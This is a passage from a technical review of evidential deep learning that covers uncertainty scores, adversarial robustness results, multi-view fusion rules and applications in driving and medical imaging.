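When evidence is the exponential of the logits, the uncertainty u rises whenever the energy E rises, so the two rank all inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. With ReLU or softplus, the rankings match only approximately.

With three classes, the scores (5, 0, 0) and (0, −5, −5) both give the first class a softmax probability of 0.987, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The energy also depends on their overall level, so it is −5.0 for the first input and about 0 for the second. The corresponding values of u are 0.02 and 0.75.

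The energy interpretation also suggests why small values of λ improve detection. The evidence target for familiar images is 1/λ, so a small λ sets a large target. To reach it, the network has to respond strongly to features that the training images share, and an unfamiliar image without those features will often produce much less evidence. This explanation doesn't depend on the target being a count of actual observations.

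Shen and colleagues tested whether the Dirichlet losses themselves mattered by replacing them with a loss that has no Bayesian justification, the squared difference between the logarithm of each parameter and the logarithm of its target. Detection was about as good as before. This supports their view that any loss with the same targets would work, and that the probabilistic derivations contribute little to performance.

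But the loss does not guarantee low evidence on unfamiliar inputs, even though image networks tend to produce it. Grefsrud and colleagues used artificial data with two features and no upper limit on their values. Most training points lay within 20 or 30 units of the centre, and the test points lay up to 1,000 units away. At the greatest distances, the evidential network gave almost no uncertainty, while a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that compares inputs by distance, gave probabilities near 0.5 and high uncertainty. The evidential network's uncertainty was probably low because a ReLU network becomes a linear function far from its training data, so its scores, and therefore the evidence, can grow without limit.

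In another test, Grefsrud and colleagues drew both classes from the same distribution, so no input contained any information about its class. With a small penalty weight, the evidential network correctly gave distant points a probability of 0.5, but its uncertainty, u, was still close to zero. Even a standard deviation of 0.01 around 0.5 would require a Dirichlet strength of about 2,500. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from three artificial datasets, and pixel values can't grow without limit as these features did. Still, the tests show that a network can give accurate probabilities even when its u is useless.

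### Inputs designed to deceive

An attacker can deliberately change the evidence. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) attacked posterior networks, prior networks, distilled ensembles and the original evidential method. They used *projected gradient descent*, which changes an image in many small steps while keeping the total change within a chosen radius. For pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to changing every value by about 0.009, which is hardly visible.

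The first attack tried only to change the predicted class, and u did not reliably rise on the altered images. At a radius of 4, the area under the precision-recall curve for telling altered images from originals was 31% for the posterior network and 43% for the evidential network. With equal numbers of both kinds, guessing scores 50% and the worst possible ranking scores 30.7%. The posterior network was therefore more certain about almost every altered image than about the originals. In one example, the attack changed the prediction for an image of a frog to deer or bird, with at least as much evidence as before.

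This result is much worse than the original evidential experiments suggested, mainly because the attack is stronger. Posterior networks and distilled ensembles did better against the single-step fast gradient sign method used in 2018.

The second attack targeted the networks' uncertainty by altering house numbers to look familiar. The table shows how well the networks distinguished them from CIFAR-10 photographs, as area under the precision-recall curve in percent.

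| Radius | Posterior network | Prior network | Distilled ensemble | Original evidential method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.8 | 54.4 | 82.8 | 80.3 |
| 0.1 | 60.5 | 40.7 | 72.0 | 58.2 |
| 0.2 | 40.7 | 30.7 | 57.2 | 46.5 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 34.6 |

Altering the familiar photographs to look unfamiliar worked about as well. Posterior networks resisted large changes better on tables of sensor readings, where density estimates are more reliable. Detection was above 99% when the attacker altered the unfamiliar readings by 4 units, but only 32% at 0.5 units.

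Kopetzki and colleagues also found that networks became less able to recognise their own errors under attack. On CIFAR-10, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from at least 93% to at most 25% at an attack radius of 1. These figures exaggerate the change because the area also depends on the network's accuracy. They make sense only if correct predictions are the positive cases, and a random ranking then scores the same as the accuracy. An attack that makes nearly every prediction wrong therefore lowers the area even if the ranking is no worse.

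Adding attacked or noisy images to the training data did not solve the problem. Kopetzki and colleagues checked this without relying on a particular attack by using *randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise to an image many times and takes the majority decision. The method guarantees that no change to the image below a certain size can reverse that decision. At the highest noise level, the ordinary posterior network classified every image as unfamiliar and the ordinary prior network classified every image as familiar, so each was robustly correct on only one kind of image.

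Training with random noise gave the evidential network a better balance, with guaranteed correct decisions for 64% of the familiar images and 86% of the unfamiliar ones. When it was trained on attacks against its uncertainty instead, those figures were 1% and nearly 100%. A report of improved robustness therefore means little unless it covers both kinds of images.

### Calibration near the data and far from it

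Grefsrud and colleagues found that all six methods were reasonably well calibrated on their artificial data where training data was plentiful. In the tails of the distribution, the neural networks were calibrated only when the true probabilities happened to match how the networks extrapolated. Errors in the tails barely affect an average over the whole test set, because few test points lie there.

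Being cautious can also conflict with matching frequencies. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.9, and someone estimates this chance from ten observations with a prior weight of 2 and a base rate of 0.5. On average, the estimate is (9 + 1)/12 = 0.83, which is too low. Without the prior, the estimate would be right on average, but a single observation would give a probability of 0 or 1. With 1,000 observations, the prior lowers the average estimate only to 0.899. A cautious prior therefore has the most effect where there is hardly any data to check calibration against.

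A classifier can be well calibrated on familiar data and still give no warning when the data changes. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that most methods are calibrated only for new data from the same source as the training data. Whether their uncertainty rises on other data depends on the method. A hospital that checks its classifier's probabilities on its own patients still doesn't know how reliable they will be on scans from another machine.

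### Errors and abstention

The methods differed much less at finding their own errors than at finding unfamiliar images. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, every method had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.90 for detecting errors on CIFAR-10. Even the natural posterior network, which usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones, reached 0.86. These scores are based on the highest projected probability, and a softmax network provides an equivalent, so they do not show that u is useful.

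A system with a higher AUROC also doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes after abstaining. On CIFAR-100, Fisher weighting had the highest AUROC for detecting errors, 0.861, but an accuracy of only 56%. Bootstrap distillation had an AUROC of 0.857 and an accuracy of 65%. Even with a perfect ranking, avoiding all errors would require rejecting 44% of the images with Fisher weighting and 35% with bootstrap distillation.

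Selective classification therefore needs two other numbers. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system answers, and *risk* is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a ten-class network with λ = 0.01 receives 1,000 images of three kinds:

| Images | Number | Errors | u | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 800 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Familiar, split evenly between two classes | 100 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
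| Unfamiliar, with no correct class | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The familiar images have the ideal output for this λ, with a Dirichlet strength of 110. The unfamiliar ones have ten units of evidence, all for one class. If the network answers everything, the risk is 158/1,000, or 15.8%. The next table shows what happens if it instead rejects the images with the highest u, or those with the lowest top probability:

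| Coverage | Risk when rejecting by u | Risk when rejecting by top probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 90% | 6.4% | 12.0% |
| 80% | 6.4% | 1.0% |

Rejecting by u removes all the unfamiliar images in the first 100 rejections, which is the best use of those rejections. Clear and ambiguous images have the same u, so the second 100 rejections are effectively random and the risk stays at 6.4%. Rejecting by top probability removes the ambiguous images first and the unfamiliar ones second.

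Even with more evidence, u would not reveal the remaining errors. The network was trained on many images similar to these, so u can be correctly low, but their labels are still unpredictable. Detecting this aleatoric uncertainty requires a score that depends on how the evidence is divided among the classes, such as the top probability or the entropy of the projected probabilities.

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as referring the image to a person, the system should answer only when its chance of error is below 10%. It can make that decision from a calibrated probability but not from u, because in this example u is 0.09 whether the chance of error is 1% or 50%.

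The original evidential loss is a partial exception. With its full penalty, ambiguous familiar images also have a high u, so rejecting images with a high u would catch many of the errors on them. But a high u would then not distinguish unfamiliar images from ambiguous familiar ones.

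## Fusing several networks with Dempster's rule

Evidential networks can use the fusion rules of subjective logic when a system has several kinds of data, called *views*, about the same object, such as a photograph and a text, or a colour image and a depth map. *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave each view its own evidential network and combined the networks' opinions with Dempster's rule. The proofs and most of the experiments below come from the extended version, *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

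The method is meant to reweight the views for each object, since a photograph may be clear for one object and blurred for the next. Many earlier systems gave a view the same weight for every object.

### From several views to one distribution

The system classifies an object in three steps:

1. Each network turns its view into evidence and then into an opinion, with W equal to the number of classes K.
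2. Dempster's rule combines the opinions. The general rule may have to handle up to 2^K masses, one for each set of classes, but these networks put belief only on single classes, so K + 1 masses are enough.
3. The usual mapping turns the fused opinion back into a Dirichlet distribution.

Suppose there are three classes. The image network has 18 units of evidence for class 1, and the text network has three units for class 2, so their uncertainty masses are 0.143 and 0.5. The fused opinion has a belief of 0.75 in class 1 and 0.125 in class 2, with u = 0.125. The image network has more influence on the result because it has more evidence, so no one has to set its weight by hand.

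The networks train together on a loss that adds up the expected cross-entropy and the usual penalty on misleading evidence, both for the fused distribution and for each view separately. The per-view terms keep each network useful on its own. On SUN RGB-D, a dataset of indoor scenes, the system classified 60.7% of the test scenes correctly from colour and depth together, 57.1% from colour alone and 52.6% from depth alone.

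Separate networks can miss patterns that appear only when the views are combined. The extended version therefore adds a *pseudo-view*, another network that receives the joined features of all the views. Its opinion enters the fusion like any other.

### What the propositions guarantee

Han and colleagues prove four propositions about adding a new view to an existing opinion:

- Belief in the correct class doesn't fall if the new view's belief in that class is at least as high as the existing opinion's highest belief in any class.
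- Any fall in belief in the correct class has a limit, which gets smaller as the new view's uncertainty rises. A vacuous view changes nothing.
- The fused u is never higher than the existing one.
- The fused u rises with the u of either view.

The guarantees about accuracy are weak. The first applies only when the new view already supports the right answer strongly, and even then the fused opinion can favour a wrong class. The limit in the second is

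b·(1 + uᴬ) / (1/(1−uᴮ) + uᴬ)

where b is the existing belief in the correct class, A is the existing opinion and B is the new view. If b is 0.857 and both views have u = 0.143, belief in the correct class can fall by up to 0.75. The proposition therefore protects against a view with little evidence, but hardly against one with a lot of evidence for the wrong class.

The third proposition follows from the formula for Dempster's rule, u = uᴬ·uᴮ/(1 − Con). All the products of the two views' masses add up to one. Removing the conflicting ones leaves

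1 − Con = uᴬ + uᴮ − uᴬ·uᴮ + Σ bₖᴬ·bₖᴮ

The last sum can't be negative, so the fused u is at most uᴬ·uᴮ/(uᴬ + uᴮ − uᴬ·uᴮ), the result of cumulative fusion. That denominator equals uᴬ + uᴮ·(1 − uᴬ), so it is at least uᴬ, and the fused u is at most uᴮ. By symmetry, the fused u is also at most uᴬ. The fused total evidence is at least the sum of the two views' totals, whichever classes the views support.

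### Experiments with noisy views

Han and colleagues tested the method on six datasets whose views were different sets of features extracted from images or text. They added random noise to one view of the test data, or to three of the six views for handwritten digits. The competing methods, which included dropout, a deep ensemble and a single evidential network, received the features of all the views joined into one input. Noise reduced their accuracy significantly, but it affected trusted fusion much less. The uncertainty u of trusted fusion usually rose as the noise became stronger.

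Without added noise, the advantage of fusion over joining the features can be small. On photographs and texts from web pages about 101 kinds of food, the method was 91.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for a single evidential network trained on the joined features.

Noisy views are also an easy test for Dempster's rule, because a network that outputs little evidence for one has little influence on the fused result. A sharp photograph of the wrong object is a harder test, because it can produce as much evidence as a photograph of the right one.

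### When two confident views disagree

Suppose again that there are three classes. One view has 18 units of evidence for class 1, and the other has 18 for class 2. Each has a belief of 6/7 in its own class and u = 1/7, or 0.143. The conflict is 6/7 × 6/7 = 36/49, which leaves 13/49 after the rule discards it. The fused opinion is then

b₁ = b₂ = (6/7 × 1/7) / (13/49) = 6/13 = 0.462

u = (1/7 × 1/7) / (13/49) = 1/13 = 0.077

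The views contradict each other completely, yet the uncertainty mass has nearly halved. Converted back to evidence, the fused opinion has 18 units for each of the two classes, so the rule has added the evidence from the views. Averaging fusion gives each of these classes nine units and leaves u at 0.143.

Han and colleagues also write that u increases when views conflict. This is true only in comparison with agreement, because the fused u is still lower than either view's own u. If the views had agreed, with 18 units each for class 1, the fused u would be even lower, at 1/49, or 0.020.

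In one test on SUN RGB-D, they called a prediction uncertain if u was higher than every belief mass. Removing the uncertain predictions reduced the misclassification rate from 38.7% to 18.7%. But the contradictory example would not count as uncertain, because its u of 0.077 is far below the belief mass of 0.462.

One can defend u on the grounds that it measures a lack of evidence, not conflict, and 36 units are more evidence than 18. The conflict still shows in the projected probabilities, which are 0.487 for each of the two classes. A system that abstains when its highest probability is low would abstain here.

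That defence justifies u as a measure of how much evidence there is, but not of how far to trust it. If the views' evidence came from 36 observations of the same process, 18 of each class, the chance that the first view would get all 18 of class 1 would be about one in nine billion. It is far more likely that one view is wrong or shows a different object. The disagreement should therefore reduce confidence in the evidence, but Dempster's rule has no way to do this.

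### Averaging and a penalty on conflict

In *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, Xu, Si and colleagues (2024) object to the guaranteed fall in uncertainty. They imagine two people watching balls being drawn from a box. One of them is colour-blind and may mistake red for green. If nobody knows which one, their disagreement shouldn't make anyone more certain of the colour.

Their method replaces Dempster's rule with averaging fusion. It also adds a penalty to the loss for each pair of views, equal to the degree of conflict used earlier for revising trust. In the example with 18 units on each side, this degree is 6/7 × 6/7 × 6/7 = 0.63. The penalty trains the networks not to contradict each other on training objects whose views do belong together, although the networks can also reduce it by outputting less evidence.

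Xu and colleagues created conflicting test sets by adding noise to some objects and replacing one view of others with a view from a different class. On the conflicting version of a face-image set, their method was 84.0% accurate, compared with 61.7% for trusted multi-view classification. On the ordinary version, the scores were 94.7% and 91.9%. But on a set of human actions, their method led by 26 points even without added conflict, so its advantage there had another cause.

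Averaging doesn't resolve the objection, because it raises u only when the new view is more uncertain than the existing opinion, whether or not the two agree. Two views with u = 0.143 always average to 0.143. Averaging is therefore a worse signal of conflict than Dempster's rule, which at least gives a higher u for the contradiction (0.077) than for agreement (0.020).

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification*, criticise averaging from the other side. If two views agree but have uncertainty masses of 0.3 and 0.8, averaging gives 0.436, so a second view in agreement with the first has made the system less certain. Their rule is

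u = C · 2uᴬuᴮ/(uᴬ + uᴮ) + (1 − C) · uᴬuᴮ

where C is the share of the products of the two views' beliefs that falls on different classes. With full agreement, C is 0 and the masses multiply. With full conflict, C is 1 and the rule becomes averaging, so the contradictory example still gives 0.143. On one collection of sleep recordings, the new rule raised accuracy from 88.4% with the method of Xu and colleagues to 88.9%.

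### Discounting a view

If fusion alone can't raise the uncertainty u enough, a system can first discount each view's opinion. This multiplies the view's belief masses by a reliability η between 0 and 1 and moves the rest to uncertainty, as in the cautious rule for trust between people. With η = 0.9 for the first view and 0.5 for the second, Dempster's rule combines the contradictory opinions into beliefs of 0.66 and 0.15, with u = 0.20.

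The system can learn such factors from data. *Evidential Deep Partial Multi-View Classification With Discount Fusion* (2024) fills in missing data, then uses learnable discount factors for the objects with missing views. Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion*, point out a limitation of a related method by Huang and colleagues, which learns one fixed factor per view and class. For example, a camera that is usually reliable keeps its high factor even when its lens is dirty.

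Bezirganyan and colleagues instead calculate the discount separately for each object. For every pair of views, they convert the degree of conflict DC into an agreement score, (1 − DC^p)^(1/p), where the researcher chooses p. The reliability η of a view is the product of its agreement scores with every other view. The method then averages the evidence of all the discounted views at once, so their order doesn't matter.

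The table compares the rules on two views with 18 units of evidence each:

| Rule | u if both support class 1 | u if they support different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.020 | 0.077 |
| Averaging | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Tian and colleagues | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| Discounting by conflict, p = 1 | 0.143 | 0.68 |
| Discounting by conflict, p = 3 | 0.143 | 0.22 |

Only discounting makes the fused opinion less certain than the original ones. To test whether this helps, Bezirganyan and colleagues replaced one view of each test object with a view from another class and measured how well u distinguished the altered objects from the originals. These are the AUROCs:

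| Dataset | Dempster's rule | Averaging | Discounting, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object photographs | 0.72 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Faces | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Birds | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Scenes | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Averaging was no better than Dempster's rule on any of the five. Discounting did far better on three, but not on the scenes, where every view had a high u. Uncertain opinions have a low degree of conflict by definition, so there was little to discount. The choice of rule usually had little effect on accuracy, which suggests the gains of Xu and colleagues came largely from other parts of their training.

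The discount can also be too harsh. If a third view joins the contradictory pair and also has 18 units for class 1, two of the three views agree. With p = 1, u still rises from 0.68 to 0.74, because every additional conflict lowers the reliability of the views involved. The size of u also depends heavily on p, so u indicates conflict but doesn't measure how likely an error is.

### Are the views independent?

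Dempster's rule assumes independent sources, as Han and colleagues state when they introduce it. For two views, independence would roughly mean that one is no more likely to be misleading when the other is. A camera and a depth sensor may be nearly independent, since poor light affects them differently, but several sets of features from one photograph are not, because a misleading photograph can distort all of them.

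The pseudo-view clearly violates the independence assumption, since it contains only the features of the other views. If two views each have 18 units of evidence for class 1, Dempster's rule gives the equivalent of 144 units. If the pseudo-view also outputs 18, the total becomes 1,026 and u drops to 0.003. The pseudo-view may well improve accuracy, as it did on most of the datasets, but the resulting u is much too low for the evidence available.

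Xu and colleagues describe their opinions as dependent, which makes averaging the appropriate rule in Jøsang's terms. Others use "independent" loosely. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Inspired Capture*, match brain signals to pictures and make four altered copies of each picture, including a blurred one and a noisy one. They treat each alteration as an "independent and autonomous evidence source", although all four start from the same picture. Their method takes a weighted average of the features, though, so it doesn't multiply the shared evidence.

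### Does u mean the same in every network?

Fusion also treats a unit of evidence from one network as equal to a unit from another. In *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that training gives no reason to expect this, because it teaches each network to favour the correct class without fixing the overall scale of its evidence. In a small test, they fed the same features to two networks and found that changing the depth of one was enough to change u. On a set of object photographs, predictions with the same u also differed in reliability between views.

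In the contradictory example, multiplying the second view's evidence by ten gives 18 units against 180. Dempster's rule then gives class 2 a probability of 0.90 and u = 0.015, although the proportions of the second view's evidence are unchanged. Joint training may reduce such mismatches, because the loss on the fused distribution penalises a view that wrongly dominates the result. This protection is weaker for a network trained separately and added later, an option Bezirganyan and colleagues mention.

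As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose a *router*, a further network that takes all the views together as input and assigns a weight to each view's evidence. The router also assigns a weight to an additional network that uses the joined features, and all the weights sum to one. Over eight datasets, the router method had an average calibration error of 18%, compared with about 40% for trusted multi-view classification and 61% for the averaging method of Xu and colleagues. On handwritten digits, the averaging method was 98% accurate but had a calibration error of 65%, so its probabilities were far too low. Averaging probably contributes to this, because the total evidence doesn't grow when six views agree.

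Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the views comparable before fusion by using held-out data to calibrate each u or normalise the evidence. The router was still 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the best of these alternatives and had lower calibration error.

The router doesn't solve the problem of conflict, though. If it had only the two contradictory views, every choice of weights would give a total of 18 units, and u would remain 0.143. It also isn't good at recognising which view is right about a particular object. A network's weight had a correlation of 0.78 with its overall accuracy, but only 0.18 with whether it was right about the object at hand. The router had mostly learned which views are good in general, much as the older systems with fixed weights did.

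## Use in driving and medical imaging

Missing evidence and conflicting evidence call for different actions, for example when a self-driving car maps its surroundings. An *occupancy grid* divides the ground around the car into small cells and records whether each is occupied. An ordinary grid stores the probability that a cell is occupied, while an evidential grid stores an opinion, made up of belief that the cell is free, belief that it is occupied, and the uncertainty mass u.

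Suppose one scan gives a cell the opinion (free 0.8, occupied 0, unknown 0.2), and the next gives it (0, 0.8, 0.2). Dempster's rule discards the conflict of 0.64 and returns (0.44, 0.44, 0.11). Another cell is behind a parked van, where no scan has reached, so its opinion is (0, 0, 1). With equal base rates, an ordinary grid would show 0.5 for both cells.

The car needs a better view of the hidden cell, so it should slow down or keep its distance until it has one. It already has a view of the contradictory cell, but a pedestrian may have stepped into that cell between the scans, or one of the readings may be wrong, so the car should watch for a moving object and check another sensor. Gao and colleagues note that this kind of conflict is neither purely aleatoric nor purely epistemic.

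### A grid learned from radar

Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein (2019), in *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation*, trained evidential networks to produce such grids from radar. An *inverse sensor model* infers the state of the surroundings from a sensor's readings. The conventional kind treats each radar detection separately, marking the cells between the sensor and the detection as probably free, the cell at the detection as probably occupied, and those behind it as unknown. Because radar detections are sparse and noisy, the car has to accumulate many of them, which is difficult at motorway speeds. A network that receives all the detections together can also use their arrangement, such as the L-shape of a partly visible car.

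The test car had four short-range radars and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances much more densely than radar. The network's input was an image of the radar detections, 128 by 128 cells. Its target was the matching patch of a map that the researchers had built from lidar scans over the whole drive, with each cell labelled free, occupied or unknown. They used 28,843 images for training and 4,775 for testing.

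The unknown cells caused a problem in training. The original evidential loss needs a target probability for each answer, and the closest one to "unknown" is 0.5. Any even split of evidence fits this target perfectly, but the variance term, 0.5/(S + 1), falls as evidence grows, from 0.167 with no evidence to 0.024 at a Dirichlet strength S of 20. The network therefore learned to output strong, conflicting evidence for cells the lidar had never observed. For these cells, Bauer and colleagues replaced the loss with (1 − u)², which is lowest when there is no evidence.

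This repair changes what u means. The original evidential networks had no training examples labelled "unknown", but this one had many. When it outputs a high u for a cell behind a parked car, it is making a well-supported prediction that the lidar would not have seen that cell. Bauer and colleagues instead relied on dropout for unfamiliar radar patterns, such as one from a kind of barrier that was absent from the training drive. They ran the network several times and used the mean of the evidence or, in a cautious version, a low percentile.

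The table shows, in percent, how four models classified the cells visible to the lidar. The softmax network treats "unknown" as a third class.

| Model | Occupied cells: called occupied / free / unknown | Free cells: called free / occupied / unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4 / 25 / 71 | 25 / 0 / 75 |
| Softmax | 71 / 17 / 12 | 76 / 16 / 8 |
| Evidential | 20 / 8 / 72 | 64 / 3 / 33 |
| Evidential, cautious | 2 / 3 / 95 | 48 / 0 / 52 |

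Bauer and colleagues emphasise that the evidential network recognised about 2.5 times as much free space as the conventional model and five times as much occupied space. The softmax network recognised more of both but made more mistakes. Whether the evidential or softmax network is safer depends on how the car treats unknown cells. If the car treats them as blocked, it would treat 8% of occupied cells as drivable with the evidential network, compared with 17% with softmax, but it would also treat 36% of free cells as blocked, compared with 24%. If the car treats unknown cells as free, it would treat 80% of occupied cells as drivable with the evidential network, compared with 29% with softmax.

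The evidential network has a lower error rate on occupied cells only because it answers less often. It answered for 28% of them and was wrong on 8% of all occupied cells, so 29% of its answers were wrong. The softmax network answered for 88% and was wrong on 17%, so 19% of its answers were wrong. A softmax network can also abstain when its highest probability is low, but Bauer and colleagues didn't test this. Their results therefore don't show that the evidential network is better at choosing when to abstain.

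The evidential network looks better in areas hidden from the lidar. The softmax network classified 32% of the free cells there as occupied and 32% as free, while the evidential network left 89% of them unknown.

### Synthetic rain and fog

A more recent driving test uses u for the whole camera image instead of for each cell. Tang and colleagues took 1,000 clear images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, and added artificial rain to half of them and artificial fog to the rest. They then compared the average u on normal and altered images for their own method and two other evidential ones:

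| Method | Normal | Rain or fog | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-EDL | 0.233 | 0.263 | 0.030 |
| F-EDL | 0.250 | 0.315 | 0.065 |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.413 | 0.581 | 0.168 |

(The paper prints the last difference as 0.138, which doesn't match its own columns.)

One proposed use is to alert a car's driver when the uncertainty u exceeds a threshold. The average values of u don't show how well that would work, because they leave out how much u varies from image to image. If u were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups, a difference of 0.168 between their averages would give an AUROC of 0.99. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the AUROC would be only 0.72. The differences also aren't directly comparable between methods, since Re-EDL may use a different prior weight. The test included no softmax network or ensemble, and didn't measure whether the images with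 high u were the ones on which a driving system would make mistakes.

In *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Corbière (2022) develops an uncertainty measure for evidential networks that is meant to detect both errors and unfamiliar inputs. He tests it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and uses street scenes only for methods that aren't evidential, so the results are indirect evidence for driving.

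### Rejecting uncertain chest X-rays

Medical studies more often test what happens when a system leaves some cases unclassified. In *Quantifying and Leveraging Predictive Uncertainty for Medical Image Assessment*, Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues (2020) trained evidential networks with the original 2018 loss to find abnormalities in chest X-rays. Radiologists often disagree about these images, and public datasets contain many labeling errors. The main test used 565 X-rays from a cancer screening trial. Two radiologists reread each X-ray, and the majority among their two readings and the original label was taken as correct.

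The researchers also tested the method on telling left from right kidneys in ultrasound images and on finding small brain metastases in MRI slices. The table gives the AUROC for each diagnosis, and the chest X-ray result is an average over five kinds of finding. The baseline is an ordinary network that gives an answer for every case.

| Task | Baseline | Evidential, all cases | Evidential, after rejecting the highest u |
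|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.89 (10% rejected), 0.91 (25%), 0.93 (50%) |
| Kidney ultrasound | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.991 (20%) |
| Brain metastases | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.925 (50%), 0.96 (80%) |

Rejecting a quarter of the X-rays noticeably improved results on the rest, but rejecting half would leave radiologists with a lot of work. The metastasis result is much less certain because it is based on 35 small metastases in 16 patients. In all three tasks, the test images came from the same collections as the training images.

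Ghesu and colleagues say that u is a better reason to reject a case than an ordinary probability. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, they rejected the baseline's cases with probabilities close to 0.5 and found that this worked poorly. But the baseline was a different network, so the test changed both the network and the score. They could have separated the two effects by also rejecting cases based on the evidential network's own probabilities.

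An opinion with high uncertainty (u) can't have a confident probability. With only two classes, a u of 0.9 keeps the probability between 0.45 and 0.55. The conference version of the work, *Quantifying and Leveraging Classification Uncertainty for Chest Radiograph Assessment* (2019), shows two X-rays with effusions that were difficult for the network to classify. Their u values are 0.90 and 0.93, and their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.48, so rejecting probabilities near 0.5 would have caught both. The same limit applies to *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, which uses an evidential network to decide whether a lesion needs a biopsy.

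Ghesu and colleagues also examined what a high u indicates. Four radiologists reread 689 X-rays from another public dataset, whose labels software had extracted from the written reports. The average u was 0.41 for the X-rays whose label the radiologists changed and 0.16 for the others. The researchers then removed the 15% of training images with the highest u and retrained the network. Its AUROC for effusion rose from 0.89 to 0.93.

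This makes u useful for finding doubtful labels, but u doesn't measure missing knowledge. It is high where the training labels of similar images disagree, as the analysis of the 2018 loss showed. A larger dataset from the same error-prone software would have the same disagreements, so u should stay high for these images.

### Sending unfamiliar eye diseases to a doctor

In *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested referral on a wider range of images. They trained an evidential network on retinal photographs from five eye clinics to recognise nine categories, including diabetic damage, glaucoma and the normal retina. The system gives a diagnosis when u is below 0.1158 and otherwise refers the image to an ophthalmologist. They chose this threshold based on how well it caught wrong diagnoses in a separate set of validation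 images.

They tested the system on photographs from the same clinics, a public collection from a different source, and photographs with early or ambiguous signs of the same conditions. The table gives average F1 scores as percentages. The F1 score combines the share of a disease's cases that the system finds with the share of its diagnoses of that disease that are right.

| Test photographs | Softmax, all | Evidential, all | Share referred | Evidential, after referral |
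|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same clinics | 92.2 | 97.3 | 9.75% | 99.6 |
| Different source | 80.7 | 87.2 | 23.2% | 97.0 |
| Early or ambiguous signs | 64.7 | 77.2 | 47.6% | 91.9 |

The system referred harder photographs more often. Most referrals were unnecessary in the sense that its diagnosis had been right. Of the 2,010 photographs from the same clinics, it referred about 196, of which it had misdiagnosed only 34. Among photographs with early or ambiguous signs, it had misdiagnosed a bit more than a third of those it referred.

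The table also shows that the threshold does not correspond to a fixed level of reliability. A u just below 0.1158 corresponds to about 69 units of evidence in every test set, but diagnoses below the threshold were much less reliable for ambiguous photographs than for photographs from the same clinics. A hospital that adopted the system would have to check the threshold on its own patients.

The system also referred between 82% and 89% of photographs that showed an unfamiliar disease or were too poor to use, and at least 96% of images that weren't photographs of the retina. Any diagnosis it gives for an unfamiliar disease is wrong. In the public collection, it would give a diagnosis for 334 of the 435 photographs of familiar conditions and 89 of the 502 photographs of unfamiliar ones, so at least 21% of its diagnoses would be wrong. The F1 score of 97.0 for this collection excludes the unfamiliar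 diseases. Such diseases should be far rarer in actual screening. If they made up 5% of patients, they would account for only about 1% of the diagnoses.

Wang and colleagues compared the evidential method with more alternatives than the chest X-ray study did. It usually did better than the entropy of a softmax network, dropout, an ensemble, and an average over altered copies of the image, but entropy was slightly better at flagging the unfamiliar diseases in the public collection. The ensemble was a weak version because its members were snapshots from a single training run instead of separately trained networks. On photographs from the same clinics, the ensemble's F1 score after referral did not differ significantly from the evidential system's.

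The good results on retinal photographs may not carry over to other medical tasks. Tang and colleagues trained networks to recognise eight types of blood cell, then tested whether they could detect unfamiliar images of bowel tissue, kidney cells and abdominal CT scans. The original evidential method averaged an AUROC of 0.30, compared with 0.44 for softmax and 0.52 for an ensemble of five networks. Its AUROC on the CT scans was only 0.15, so it usually assigned more evidence to a scan than to a blood cell image. Their own method averaged 0.75. They suspect that staining and differences between imaging devices produce abnormally large feature values, which an ordinary output layer turns into evidence.

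### Brain tumours and liver fibrosis

A *segmentation* network outlines a tumour by classifying every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. *Belief function-based semi-supervised learning for brain tumor segmentation* (Huang, Ruan and Denoeux, 2021) uses belief functions to deal with the uncertain boundaries of tumours. *TBraTS* (2022) adds subjective logic to an existing segmentation network so that it outputs an opinion for each voxel, which gives a map of u that a doctor can view next to the outline. The paper reports that the method was competitive with earlier ones on a standard set of brain scans. It also compares the method's maps with those of other methods after random noise was added to the scans.

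A map of this kind can show where an outline is doubtful, but not which patients need a second look. Suppose a scan has a million voxels and u rises from 0.05 to 0.85 on the 2,000 voxels at a disputed boundary. The scan's average u rises by only 0.0016, although that boundary may determine where a surgeon cuts. A hospital that wants to refer whole scans therefore needs a summary that focuses on the region around the tumour, and it has to test that summary separately.

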